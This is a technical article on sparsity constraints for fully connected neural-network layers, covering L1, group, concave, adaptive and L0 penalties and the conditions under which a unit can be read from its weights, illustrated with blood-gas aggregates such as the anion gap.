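# Sparsity Constraints on Fully Connected Layers for Learning Interpretable Aggregates of Features

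## What it takes to read a unit from its weights

A fully connected layer, or dense layer, turns one list of numbers into another. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, usually followed by a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million weights, nearly all nonzero, and nobody can tell what an output stands for by looking at its thousand weights.

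One remedy is to force most of the weights to zero, so that each output depends on only a few inputs. If those inputs have names, such as sodium in the blood or the activity of a gene, a person can describe the output as a small combination of them. Researchers have tried this on tables of measurements, biological data, images and language. Some claim that the resulting combinations are meaningful and that the same ones return when someone retrains the network. Both claims presuppose that a person can read an output from its weights, which requires more than setting most of them to zero.

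Each output of a layer is a *unit*. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, a unit computes

h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's are weights, b is a constant called the bias, and σ is the nonlinear function. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values alone. The weight between one input and one unit is a *connection*, and it is active when it is not zero. The inputs with active connections to a unit form its *support*. What a unit with a small support computes is an *aggregate* of those inputs.

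Clinicians calculate aggregates by hand. *Mastering blood gas interpretation* (Habib, Nair and colleagues, 2025) gives two that together use five blood results. The anion gap is sodium minus the sum of chloride and bicarbonate. The calculated osmolality is twice the sodium plus glucose plus urea. In the paper's worked case, a 55-year-old man was found near empty antifreeze containers. His sodium is 140, his chloride 100 and his bicarbonate 7, so his anion gap is 33, where 8 to 12 is normal. His glucose is 6 and his urea 5, so his calculated osmolality is 291. The laboratory measured 360, and the discrepancy suggests poisoning.

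A small network could take these five results and return two risk scores, with one unit for each formula. Six of the ten possible connections from results to units are active. With a ReLU and a bias of −12, the anion-gap unit outputs zero for gaps up to 12 and the excess over 12 for larger gaps. For this patient the excess is 21, which Habib and colleagues also compute to check for further disorders.

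### Where the zeros are

A layer can be sparse in different ways, and not all of them make its units easier to read from their weights. *Weight sparsity* means that most connections are zero for every patient, while *activation sparsity* means that most units output zero on any one example. For a patient with a normal anion gap, the anion-gap unit outputs zero, but its three connections still have nonzero weights. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) makes the same distinction between "model" and "ephemeral" sparsity. ReLU produces some activation sparsity on its own, as *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) notes, and a penalty on the activations produces more, but neither limits how many inputs a unit is connected to. A network can have both kinds of sparsity. In the sparsest language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues,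 2025), about one weight in 1,000 and one activation in four are nonzero.

Activation sparsity makes units easier to label from examples. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests this on a language model that keeps only the strongest activations. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini described the contexts that activated the neuron most, then used only that description to sort 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron. It sorted 86.6% correctly on average, compared with 66.7% for neurons in a model of the same width without this filter. Such a label describes when a neuron fires, but it doesn't show whether the neuron's value depends on a few inputs or thousands.

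*Feature selection*, by contrast, drops an input from the whole network. *LassoNet* (Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) ties all of an input's first-layer connections to one coefficient, so the network stops using the input when that coefficient reaches zero. On protein measurements from mice, about 35 proteins were enough for the best accuracy, which is useful to a laboratory that pays for each measurement. Feature selection helps much less with reading the hidden units, because every unit can still use all 35 proteins. Likewise, a blood model could need only five of fifty tests while each of its units mixes all five.

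### Why dense units are arbitrary

A dense unit has a more basic problem than its number of weights. If we ignore the bias and the ReLU, the blood network is linear, and we can replace its two units with their sum and their difference.

| Unit | Sodium | Chloride | Bicarbonate | Glucose | Urea | Value for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anion gap | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Osmolality | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 291 |
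| Sum of the two | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 324 |
| Difference | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −258 |

The next layer can undo the change. Half of 324 plus half of −258 is 33 again, and half of 324 minus half of −258 is 291. Both risk scores are unchanged for this patient and every other, so no amount of prediction data can show which pair of units is better. A clinician would recognise the original pair at once but could not interpret "minus the total of all five results".

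In general, write the first layer's weights as a matrix W₁ with one row per unit, and the second layer's as W₂. The network computes W₂W₁x, and for any invertible matrix R,

W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁).

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list this as the basic symmetry of linear networks. *LaMe* (2026) derives the same freedom outside neural networks, for a statistical model in which a few hidden variables carry the influence of some measurements on others. The rows of W₁ are therefore one choice among infinitely many, and the choice a training run reaches depends on its initial weights.

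Something other than accuracy has to pick the readable version. Training can add a cost on the weights themselves:

- An *L2 penalty* adds the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, times a constant.
- An *L1 penalty* adds the sum of their absolute values, times a constant.
- An *L0 constraint* limits how many weights may differ from zero.

How training gets weights to exactly zero is a separate matter. What counts here is which version of the units each cost favours. Take two units over four inputs, each adding up its own pair:

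W₁ = [[1, 1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1, 1]].

Rotating the units by 45 degrees changes the rows to (0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71), which removes all four zeros. The sum of squares stays at 4, because each of the eight new weights contributes one half, but the sum of absolute values rises from 4 to 5.66. At any angle θ, the sum of absolute values is 4(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which is smallest at multiples of 90 degrees, where the units only swap places or change sign. The L1 penalty is therefore lowest for the readable version, while the L2 penalty is the same for every rotation. The same is true of the blood units, even though both use sodium. Replacing them with their sum and difference, scaled by 1/√2 so that the change is a pure rotation and reflection, keeps the sum of squares at 9 but raises the sum of absolute values from 7 to about 8.5.

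Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) state in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* that, in deep linear networks, an L2 penalty removes the freedom to apply any invertible matrix between layers but leaves the freedom to rotate. An L1 penalty, according to *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020), is unchanged when coordinates are swapped but not under rotations in general. This difference also affects how much data a model needs. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) cites a result that, for logistic regression with an L1 penalty, the number of training examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs, while for any rotationally invariant method, including L2, it grows at least linearly in the worst case.

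The 45-degree example makes L1 look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out W₂. If two outputs each use one unit, rotation increases the L1 penalty on W₂ too, and the conclusion stands. But if a single output adds the two units together, rotation lets one unit compute the sum of all four inputs. The other unit is then unnecessary, and the L1 total over both layers falls from 6 to about 4.2. Nothing in such a task separates the pairs, so the penalty merges them. Penalising W₁ alone doesn't solve this, since halving W₁ and doubling W₂ lowers that penalty without changing any prediction.

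L1 can also fail when supports overlap. The same problem arises in factor analysis, which explains many observed variables by a few hidden factors and has the same rotational freedom. In *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems*, Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022) prove that if each variable depends on at most one factor, the sum of absolute values is smallest at the true weights, up to the order and signs of the factors. They also give an example with seven variables and two factors, where three variables depend on both. In that example, the L1 minimum lies at a different rotation, with fewer zeros than the true weights. Minimising the sum of the square roots of the absolute values does recover the true weights, but the optimisation is harder. The two criteria gave similar answers in most of their simulated and real data, so they still recommend starting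 with L1.

Most networks in use have nonlinear units, and ReLU removes the rotational freedom. If two units receive 1 and −1, their ReLU outputs add up to 1, while the ReLU of the sum is 0, so mixing before the function gives a different result from mixing after it. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes the two freedoms that remain. One can reorder the units, and one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Some ReLU networks may have further symmetries, but *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that others have none, and that the parameter settings without further symmetries take up a nonzero volume of the parameter space, so they are not isolated exceptions. A dense ReLU unit is therefore much less arbitrary than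 a dense linear one, but it is no easier to read because it still has a weight on every input.

### What a reading requires

A person can read a unit from its weights when the inputs have names, few of the weights are nonzero, the signs and sizes of the weights are comparable, and the unit's role in the output is known. Sparsity ensures only that few of the weights are nonzero.

The first requirement is that the input features have meaningful names, because a reader interprets the unit by combining them. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and he points out that this rules out models built on anonymous or heavily engineered features, however simple the arithmetic. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) applies the same requirement to linear regression. Pixels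 don't meet it, because a pixel has fixed coordinates but what it depicts changes when the object moves. Lemhadri and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten fives from sixes using 220 selected pixels, and their map of pixel importance shows that the lower left of the six matters most. A viewer can see this on the map but would not get it from a list of 220 coordinates and weights. A unit with only three pixels in its support would be no easier to read from such a list.

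How small a support has to be is partly an empirical question. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people on a linear model of New York apartment prices. Participants saw a version with two inputs or one with eight, with the weights visible or hidden, and the predictions were the same in every version. Those who saw two weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw eight, still a small number, were worst in the first two experiments, behind people who saw no weights at all. The participants were laypeople reading a whole model, and a specialist reading one unit may be able to handle more weights.

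The same experiments show that being able to read a model's weights does not always help people correct its mistakes. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it adds $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. In the last experiment, the gap nearly vanished when a note pointed out the odd apartments, so information overload is the likely cause.

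Weights within a unit can be compared only if its inputs vary on similar scales. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) gives the usual rule for linear models: the sign and size of a weight indicate an input's contribution. An example in scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* shows why scale matters. In a model of the logarithm of hourly wages, the largest weight, −0.117, is for not being a union member, while the weight for a year of experience is 0.035. But experience varies by decades, and union membership only between 0 and 1. When each weight is multiplied by the standard deviation of its input, the largest values are for experience, age and education. Comparing weights across ReLU units also requires taking their outgoing weights into account, because the units can be rescaled. A unit with incoming weights ten times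 larger than another's may have outgoing weights ten times smaller.

A weight describes what the unit does with an input, given the other inputs, and reading its size or sign as a fact about how that input relates to the outcome is often wrong. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, where one is signal plus noise, the other is the noise alone, and weights of 1 and −1 recover the signal exactly. The second input has as large a weight as the first but contains no signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease linked to blood pressure but not to age, where a model may still need age to correct for the way normal blood pressure rises over a lifetime. Lipton's example is vaccination, whose weight in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes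 old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

The unit's role in the output is the easiest condition to overlook because the small example meets it automatically. The anion-gap unit there feeds one risk score directly, so a positive outgoing weight means that a wider gap raises the score. If another dense layer sits between the unit and the score, the unit's three weights are still easy to read, but its effect on the score depends on every other unit it is combined with in that layer. A high gap might then raise the score for one patient and lower it for another. Some designs therefore keep units separate in the later layers as well.

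## Penalties that shrink connections to zero

By the early 1990s, researchers could train networks by backpropagation but could seldom say what the hidden units had learned. Ishikawa and Yamamoto (1994), in *Discovery of Rules and Generalization by Structural Learning of Neural Networks*, identified this as the main obstacle to extracting explicit rules from a trained network. They proposed "structural learning with forgetting", in which every training step also moves every weight a small fixed distance towards zero. A connection survives only if the prediction loss keeps moving it away from zero. On a database of mushrooms, they could write the surviving connections as Boolean functions (features joined by "and", "or" and "not") that separate edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

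A fixed decay of this kind is an L1 penalty, which statisticians call the *lasso*. Training minimises

L(w) + λ Σ|wᵢ|,

where L is the prediction loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope of |w| is 1 or −1 however small w is, so a gradient step of size η moves each weight by ηλ towards zero. An L2 penalty instead shrinks each weight by a percentage, and a percentage of a tiny weight is tinier still.

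### How a weight reaches exactly zero

Under plain gradient descent, the constant pull rarely brings a weight to exactly zero. If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.05, the pull moves a weight by 0.005 at each step, so a weight of 0.003 that makes no difference to the predictions moves to −0.002, then back to 0.003, and so on indefinitely. Software usually treats the slope of |w| at zero as zero, but this only helps the few weights that land exactly there. Replacing |w| with the smooth function √(w² + ε) stops the jumping, but the pull then fades near zero and the weight settles at some small value. Either way, someone has to choose a cut-off at the end and delete every weight below it in size. Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues (2016), in *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks*, accept this final step. Allerbo and Jörnsten (2020), in *Flexible, Non-parametric Modeling Using Regularized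 Neural Networks*, object that the cut-off is one more thing to tune.

*Soft thresholding* avoids the cut-off. Each iteration first takes a gradient step on the prediction loss alone, and then applies

w → sign(w) · max(|w| − ηλ, 0).

With the same numbers, a weight of 0.200 becomes 0.195, and a weight of −0.040 becomes −0.035. The weight of 0.003 becomes exactly zero, because any weight that would cross zero is set to zero instead.

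The rule also shows when a connection stays off. A gradient step moves a weight from zero to −ηg, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and the threshold returns it to zero whenever |g| ≤ λ. A connection therefore stays at zero unless switching it on would reduce the loss by more than λ per unit of weight.

According to Allerbo and Jörnsten, soft thresholding does not combine with optimisers that use momentum, such as Adam, which most people use to train networks. They therefore run Adam on the penalised loss until many weights are close to zero, then switch to soft thresholding for the last stage.

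### Penalising weights in groups

The penalty can also apply to several weights at once, and the choice of group determines what disappears.

| Weights penalised together | What a zero removes | What it does for a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight alone | One connection | Makes one unit's support smaller |
| All weights leaving an input | The input, for the whole network | Shortens the list of inputs that any unit can use |
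| All weights entering a unit | The unit | Leaves fewer units to read, with supports as large as before |

The *group lasso* penalises the length of each group of weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Its version of the threshold multiplies the whole group by max(1 − ηλ/length, 0). If ηλ is 0.1, a group with weights 0.3 and 0.4 has length 0.5 and shrinks to 0.24 and 0.32, while a group with weights 0.03 and 0.04 becomes zero. All the weights in a surviving group shrink in proportion, so none of them reaches zero alone. If each group holds all the weights from one input, the group lasso therefore selects features but leaves every unit connected to every input that remains.

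*An Equivalence between Bayesian Priors and Penalties in Variational Inference* (2020) treats grouping by unit as the standard form and grouping by input as the "reversed" one. Scardapane and colleagues group all the weights that leave each node, throughout the network. Setting an input's group to zero amounts to feature selection, while a hidden unit whose group is zero can be deleted because nothing downstream uses it. A plain L1 penalty removes a unit only if it clears all the unit's incoming or all its outgoing connections, which they point out depends largely on the initial weights. They also found the group penalty insufficient alone, because the surviving groups can stay dense. Adding an L1 penalty on the single weights gives the *sparse group lasso*, which they report is about as accurate as L1 and L2 penalties but leaves far fewer units in every layer.

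LassoNet reaches feature selection without a group penalty. The coefficient that controls each input j is a direct weight θⱼ from the input to the output, bypassing the hidden layers. Lemhadri and colleagues put the L1 penalty on these direct weights only, and limit the input's connections to the hidden units:

|Wⱼₖ| ≤ M|θⱼ| for every unit k.

With M = 0, only the direct weights remain and the model is an ordinary linear lasso, while a very large M leaves the network practically unconstrained. To test the method, Lemhadri and colleagues added 13 columns of random noise to the 13 inputs of a Boston house-price data set. The test error was lowest when the model used 13 of the 26 inputs, 12 of them from the original data.

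### Fewer inputs without smaller supports

The sparse group lasso looks like the natural choice for readable units, since its L1 part works on single connections. Feng and Simon (2019), in *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification*, tested it where data are scarce and inputs plentiful. For the weights θⱼ that leave input j, the penalty is

λ[(1 − α)‖θⱼ‖₁ + α‖θⱼ‖₂],

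where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and ‖·‖₂ the length. At α = 0 it is the lasso and at α = 1 the group lasso. Each iteration takes a gradient step, soft-thresholds the single weights by ηλ(1 − α), and then shrinks each group by ηλα. The upper layers get a weak L2 penalty.

Feng and Simon prove that, under certain conditions, the excess prediction error of the best penalised network grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, and that the weights on irrelevant inputs tend to zero as the amount of data grows. The proof applies to the global minimum, which training may not find, but the rates in their simulations were close to those predicted. On a logarithmic scale, the error fell with a slope of 1.03 (predicted 1) and the irrelevant weights with a slope of 0.58 (predicted 0.5).

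On real data, the method was good at discarding inputs:

| Task | Inputs available | Inputs kept, on average | Error | Error of the same kind of network with only an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riboflavin production in bacteria, from gene activity (71 samples) | 4,088 | 45 | 0.116 | 0.145 |
| Leukaemia type, from gene activity (128 patients) | 12,625 | 44 | 0.149 | 0.183 |
| Binding of peptides to one immune receptor (3,370 measurements) | 297 | 154 | 0.147 | 0.249 |

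Much of this benefit comes from selecting inputs, and a network adds little on the gene data. A linear lasso had an error of 0.128 on riboflavin using only 20 genes, and its error of 0.141 on leukaemia was slightly lower than the network's. On the peptides, where amino acids interact, the linear lasso did far worse, with an error of 0.247.

In one of Feng and Simon's simulations, the true function was a sum of six curves, each depending on one input, and the data also contained 44 irrelevant inputs. A faithful network would have connected each first-layer unit to a single input. In a run with 2,000 training examples, the network instead kept 43 inputs, and its units had between 36 and 43 active connections. Feng and Simon attribute this to the small sample and a tendency of networks to fit interactions. They also present the result as a sign that the L1 part of the penalty encourages small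 supports, which is generous because a unit with 36 inputs is no easier to interpret than one with 43.

The penalty does not prevent this outcome, because it grows in proportion to the weights' absolute values and does not directly limit the support sizes. If λ is low enough for good predictions, hundreds of tiny weights may still reduce the prediction loss by more than they add to the penalty.

### The scaling loophole

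The freedom to rescale ReLU units causes a more basic problem when only the first layer carries a penalty. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers* (2023) writes this freedom out. For a unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight v, and for any positive number c,

v · ReLU(w·x + b) = (v/c) · ReLU(cw·x + cb).

The anion-gap unit's three weights, 1, −1 and −1, incur a penalty of 3λ. Scaling them by c = 0.01 reduces the penalty to 0.03λ, and the outgoing weight rises from 1 to 100 to compensate. A smaller c brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. In theory, therefore, an L1 penalty on the first layer of a ReLU network has no effect on which function is best, however large λ is. In practice it has some effect because training stops long before the weights have drifted that far, but the effect depends on the step size and the number of steps.

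Units with other nonlinear functions are less prone to this problem. For example, the output of a tanh unit levels off at 1 and −1, so shrinking its incoming weights changes what it computes by making it more nearly linear. LassoNet with ReLU units is prone to the problem because it leaves the upper layers unpenalised. If there are enough hidden units to take over the linear part of the prediction, the direct weights and the first-layer weights can shrink together. The housing result suggests that training does not shrink them very far in this way.

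Luo and Halabi (2023), in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*, describe the loophole and close it as Feng and Simon do, with an L2 penalty on the other layers. The combined penalty is not simply the sum of its parts, because training can still choose c. For one unit, with λ on the incoming weights and μ on the square of the outgoing weight, the cost after rescaling is

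λc‖w‖₁ + μv²/c².

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

c³ = 2μv² / (λ‖w‖₁).

At this value the first term is exactly twice the second, so the total is 3μv²/c². Substituting c gives

3(λ²μ/4)^(1/3) · (‖w‖₁|v|)^(2/3).

For the anion-gap unit with λ = μ = 1, the cost before rescaling is 3 + 1 = 4. Rescaling lowers it to a minimum of 3.93, at c = 0.87. Driving c towards zero no longer reduces the cost, because the second term grows without limit.

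What remains is a penalty on the product ‖w‖₁|v|, which one can call the unit's strength, raised to the power 2/3. Pieper and Petrosyan (2020), in *Nonconvex Penalization for Sparse Neural Networks*, prove the general rule. If the penalty uses the power q for the incoming weights and p for the outgoing one, the strength appears with the exponent pq/(p + q). Some common combinations give:

| Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Cost of a unit at the best scale, up to a constant |
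|---|---|---|
| L1 | No penalty | 0 |
| L2 | L2 | ‖w‖₂\|v\| |
| L1 | L2 | (‖w‖₁\|v\|)^(2/3) |
| L1 | L1 | (‖w‖₁\|v\|)^(1/2) |

The L2 penalties in the second row can also produce sparsity. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) shows that squared penalties on both layers amount to an L1 penalty on the output weights, once each unit's incoming weights w are rescaled to length 1. This can remove whole units, but it doesn't set individual connections to zero, because the penalty on w depends only on its length.

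An exponent below 1 penalizes one strong unit less than several weak ones with the same total strength. Splitting a unit into two identical halves raises its penalty under the 2/3 power by 26%, so duplicates tend to disappear, which helps a reader. But the same preference can merge units that should stay separate, as the plain L1 penalty on both layers does when one output adds up two units that each sum a pair of inputs. Under the 2/3 power, those two units have strengths 2 and 2 and a total penalty of 2 · 2^(2/3) = 3.17, while a single unit that adds all four inputs has strength 4 and a penalty of 2.52. If the inputs are always positive, as blood results are, both ReLUs are always on and the merged unit gives the same predictions. Closing the loophole therefore does not prevent the merging.

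The steep rise near zero also means that, for exponents below 1, the network with every unit switched off is always a local minimum, as Pieper and Petrosyan note. This is because when a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight are all zero, the loss has zero gradient with respect to each of them, so training cannot switch the unit back on. This probably helps explain why it matters so much whether training starts with an empty or a dense network. A linear lasso is usually fitted by starting with a large λ and an empty model, then lowering λ gradually, but Lemhadri and colleagues found that networks generalise better if one starts dense and raises λ. Luo and Halabi found that starting empty failed outright, because the network kept the same few inputs as λ fell and then jumped to using all of them.

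In deeper networks, any layer can be scaled up if another is scaled down to match. *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) considers the same penalty applied to every layer. When whole layers are rescaled to minimize the total penalty, that total depends only on the product of the layers' separate penalties. One layer can then be dense if another's penalty is small enough to compensate, so a low total doesn't guarantee that the first layer, whose inputs are named, is sparse.

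Squared penalties can also produce an L1 penalty if each weight is written as a product, w = uv, with the penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²) on its factors. For a given w, this penalty is smallest when the factors are equal in size, and it then equals λ|w|. Ordinary gradient descent can train the two factors without soft thresholding. If the slope of the loss with respect to w stays below λ in absolute value, both factors decay exponentially. They never reach exactly zero, but after enough steps their product is many orders of magnitude smaller than the active weights, so the choice of cut-off hardly matters.

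### Fixing the upper layers

One can fix the size of the upper-layer weights instead of penalising them. *A phase transition for finding needles in nonlinear haystacks* (Ma, Sardy and colleagues, 2022) divides the vector of weights entering each unit above the first layer by its length, so that it always has length 1. It applies an L1 penalty only to the first-layer weights and the biases. The normalisation prevents large weights in the upper layers from compensating for small weights in the first.

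For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and one output, and leaving biases aside, this leads back to the 2/3 power. If the squares of the outgoing weights must add up to 1, the cheapest way to produce units with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on costs

λ(s₁^(2/3) + s₂^(2/3) + …)^(3/2),

which puts any two networks in the same order as the L2 penalty does. So the preference for few, strong units is the same. The practical gain is that there is one parameter to choose instead of two.

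Ma and colleagues choose that parameter without any validation data. They ask how large λ must be for the network to ignore its inputs when these have nothing to do with the response. By the price rule, every first-layer weight stays at zero if λ exceeds the steepest slope of the loss there. For their simplest regression network, that slope is

maxⱼ |Σᵢ xᵢⱼ(yᵢ − ȳ)| / ‖y − ȳ‖₂,

which measures how strongly the response varies with the single most closely related input. They simulate many responses of pure noise, compute this number for each, and take a high percentile as λ. Their loss is the square root of the usual sum of squared errors, which makes the unknown noise level cancel out. The method needs a slope at zero, so they replace ReLU with a smooth approximation. They also raise λ in six stages, from 27% to 98% of the chosen value, before the final fit, to avoid deleting useful connections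 too early.

They then measured how often the network used exactly the right inputs. The linear test had 100 examples and 200 inputs, of which 0 to 16 mattered. With few relevant inputs, the network nearly always found the exact set, but beyond a certain number the success rate dropped quickly to zero. Statisticians call this drop a *phase transition*, and it is well known in linear models. The network did almost as well as a lasso, which assumes a linear relationship.

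The nonlinear test used sums of terms such as 10|x₂ − x₁|, with 500 examples and 50 inputs. The same pattern appeared, and when no input mattered the rate of false discoveries was close to the intended 5%. Feng and Simon's method, with its parameters tuned on validation data, showed no such plateau of near-certain success and made many more false discoveries. But it predicted better, because the λ that Ma and colleagues use shrinks the useful weights too. The nonlinear test seemed to need at least about ten examples per input, and few gene data sets have close to that many.

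The phase transition concerns inputs to the whole network, and an input counts as found if any unit has a nonzero weight on it. In the nonlinear test, each correct unit would compare one pair of inputs, but a network whose units mixed all the relevant inputs would have scored just as well. The result is therefore good evidence about feature selection but little evidence about whether the network found the right aggregates.

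The results on the riboflavin data come closer to a readable unit. Ma and colleagues' network kept one active unit out of 20, with nine nonzero parameters, whereas Feng and Simon kept 45 genes. The genes that the unit uses include the two selected by a deliberately cautious linear method. The correct genes are unknown, and some genes are strongly correlated, so another sample might lead to a different selection. Ma and colleagues conclude that a linear model seems sufficient here, so this readable network is close to a short linear regression.

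### Over-shrinkage and false positives

Soft thresholding subtracts the same amount from important and unimportant weights. Suppose the loss for one weight is ½(w − 2)², which is minimized at w = 2. Adding an L1 penalty λ|w| moves the minimum to 2 − λ. If irrelevant inputs produce slopes of up to 0.5 by chance, excluding them requires λ = 0.5, which reduces the useful weight to 1.5, a quarter too small. Lowering λ brings the useful weight closer to 2 but also gives some irrelevant inputs nonzero weights. Choosing λ by prediction error on held-out data tends to favor these lower values and therefore keep too many inputs.

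Luo and Halabi show that a network with a group lasso can select inputs poorly, using a simulated outcome that depends nonlinearly on four inputs. With 500 examples and 1,000 inputs, the network kept 245 inputs on average and still missed 29% of the relevant ones. Even with only 20 inputs, it kept 19.

They propose *concave penalties*, which start out like the lasso and level off for larger weights. One of them, the minimax concave penalty or MCP, has the slope λ(1 − t/(aλ)) for a group of length t, falling to zero at t = aλ. Beyond that point a larger weight costs nothing extra. With a = 3, λ = 1 and a step size of 1, the two thresholds treat a group as follows:

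| Length before the threshold | After group lasso | After MCP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

In the test with 1,000 inputs, MCP kept 4.1 inputs on average and missed 6% of the relevant ones. The smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty (SCAD), which levels off in a similar way, also kept 4.1 and missed 7%. Classification was harder, and there MCP kept 6.5 inputs and missed 16% of the relevant ones, while the group lasso kept 165 and missed 22%. On data from a prostate cancer trial with 631 patients and 635 variables, models trained with each of the three penalties predicted survival about equally well, but those using MCP or SCAD needed fewer variables.

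These comparisons put the lasso at some disadvantage, because Luo and Halabi chose λ by prediction on a validation set, which makes the lasso keep too many inputs. Ma and colleagues kept the L1 penalty but chose λ by a different rule, and got few false discoveries but worse prediction. A concave penalty largely avoids this trade-off. Like the group lasso, Luo and Halabi's penalty applies to whole inputs, so a network that finds all four relevant inputs may still mix them in every unit.

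Concave penalties can also reduce the number of units. Pieper and Petrosyan consider networks in which every unit's incoming weights have length 1 and the penalty applies to each outgoing weight v. An L1 penalty is the same for one unit with outgoing weight 1 as for two near-copies with weights of 0.5, and the copies may fit the data slightly better. With many data points, they found clusters of almost identical units with tiny outgoing weights. The penalty log(1 + |v|) is 0.69 for the single unit and 0.81 for the pair. In an example with one input and 5,000 data points, a penalty of this kind gave a much smaller network that fit equally well. This kind of penalty has a finite slope at zero, unlike the 2/3 power, so the empty network is not automatically a local minimum.

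For small supports, the correction has to act on individual connections. The *adaptive lasso* does this by giving each weight its own penalty, λ|w|/|ŵ|², where ŵ is the weight's value after earlier training. The penalty per unit of |w| is λ when ŵ is 1 and 100λ when ŵ is 0.1. Allerbo and Jörnsten first train the network to convergence without any penalty, because stopping early leaves the weights too similar in size for their penalties to differ much.

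Their main test resembles the one in which Feng and Simon's units stayed dense. The response was a sum of four curves, each depending on one input, and a fifth input had no effect. The adaptive lasso kept 10 of the 50 tanh units, each connected to exactly one input, and several units together formed each curve. Its test error was 0.04, compared with 0.13 for the plain lasso, which penalized all connections equally. The plain lasso also flattened the fourth curve to an average slope of 0.43, while the adaptive version gave 1.72 and the true value was 2.23. With 1,000 examples and only five inputs, this was a much easier problem than Feng and Simon's, which had 50 inputs, so it doesn't show that the adaptive lasso would have succeeded there.

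The same method also worked on real measurements of air pollution in the United Kingdom, with 11 candidate inputs. Allerbo (2020), in *Lasso Regularized Neural Networks*, reports that the most complex component had three inputs with the adaptive lasso and nine with the plain lasso. Predictions were as good as those of a published model whose components statisticians had chosen by hand. *Proximal Iteration for Nonlinear Adaptive Lasso* (2024) learns the individual penalties together with the weights, instead of fixing them from an earlier run. In its application to vaccination behaviour, forcing the network to be sparse improved the projection.

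Even with the adaptive lasso, one unit can mix inputs that act separately in the true relationship, a problem called *entangling*. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so training can attach an input with a linear effect to a unit that already has another input, which avoids the penalty for using a separate unit. Allerbo and Jörnsten saw no practical way to write a penalty against entangling, so they correct it after training. They group the units that share the same inputs and check how the group's output responds to each input. If the slope for one input is nearly constant across the data, they move that input to its own linear unit.

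## Capping the inputs of each unit and keeping units separate in later layers

An L1 or group penalty applies to the connections of a whole layer, and their distribution among the units is determined in training. A layer has 20 active connections if ten units have two inputs each, or if one unit has eleven inputs and the other nine have one each. Even a penalty on the exact number of connections can favour the less readable layout. When one output adds up two units that each sum a pair of inputs, merging the two units into one cuts the connections from six to five, so this penalty favours the merger, as L1 does. A limit of two inputs per unit prevents the merger because the merged unit would need four.

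### Gates that open and close connections

An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for every nonzero weight, whatever its size. It doesn't shrink the weights that remain nonzero, and multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 0.01 doesn't lower the penalty. Training with it is difficult because the penalty is flat except for a jump at zero, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, and there are too many patterns of zeros to try them all unless the network is very small.

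Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, get around this with random gates. They write each weight as θ̃z, where θ̃ is an ordinary weight and z is a gate between 0 and 1. At every training step, the computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each gate and calculates

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β),

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

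The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts log α, which makes the gate lean towards open or closed, while β stays at 2/3 and controls how strongly the draws cluster near the two ends. The second line stretches s to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off both ends, so that z has a real chance of being exactly 0 or exactly 1. The probability that a gate is not zero is

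sigmoid(log α − β log(0.1/1.1)) ≈ sigmoid(log α + 1.6).

The probability that a connection is active changes smoothly with log α, so gradient descent can lower it. The penalty is λ times the expected number of active connections, which is the sum of these probabilities.

A gate with log α = 0 is nonzero in 83% of random draws during training. After training, the gate takes the fixed value 1.2 · sigmoid(log α) − 0.1, again clipped to the range 0 to 1. This value is exactly zero when log α is below about −2.4, but a gate at that threshold is nonzero in 31% of draws during training.

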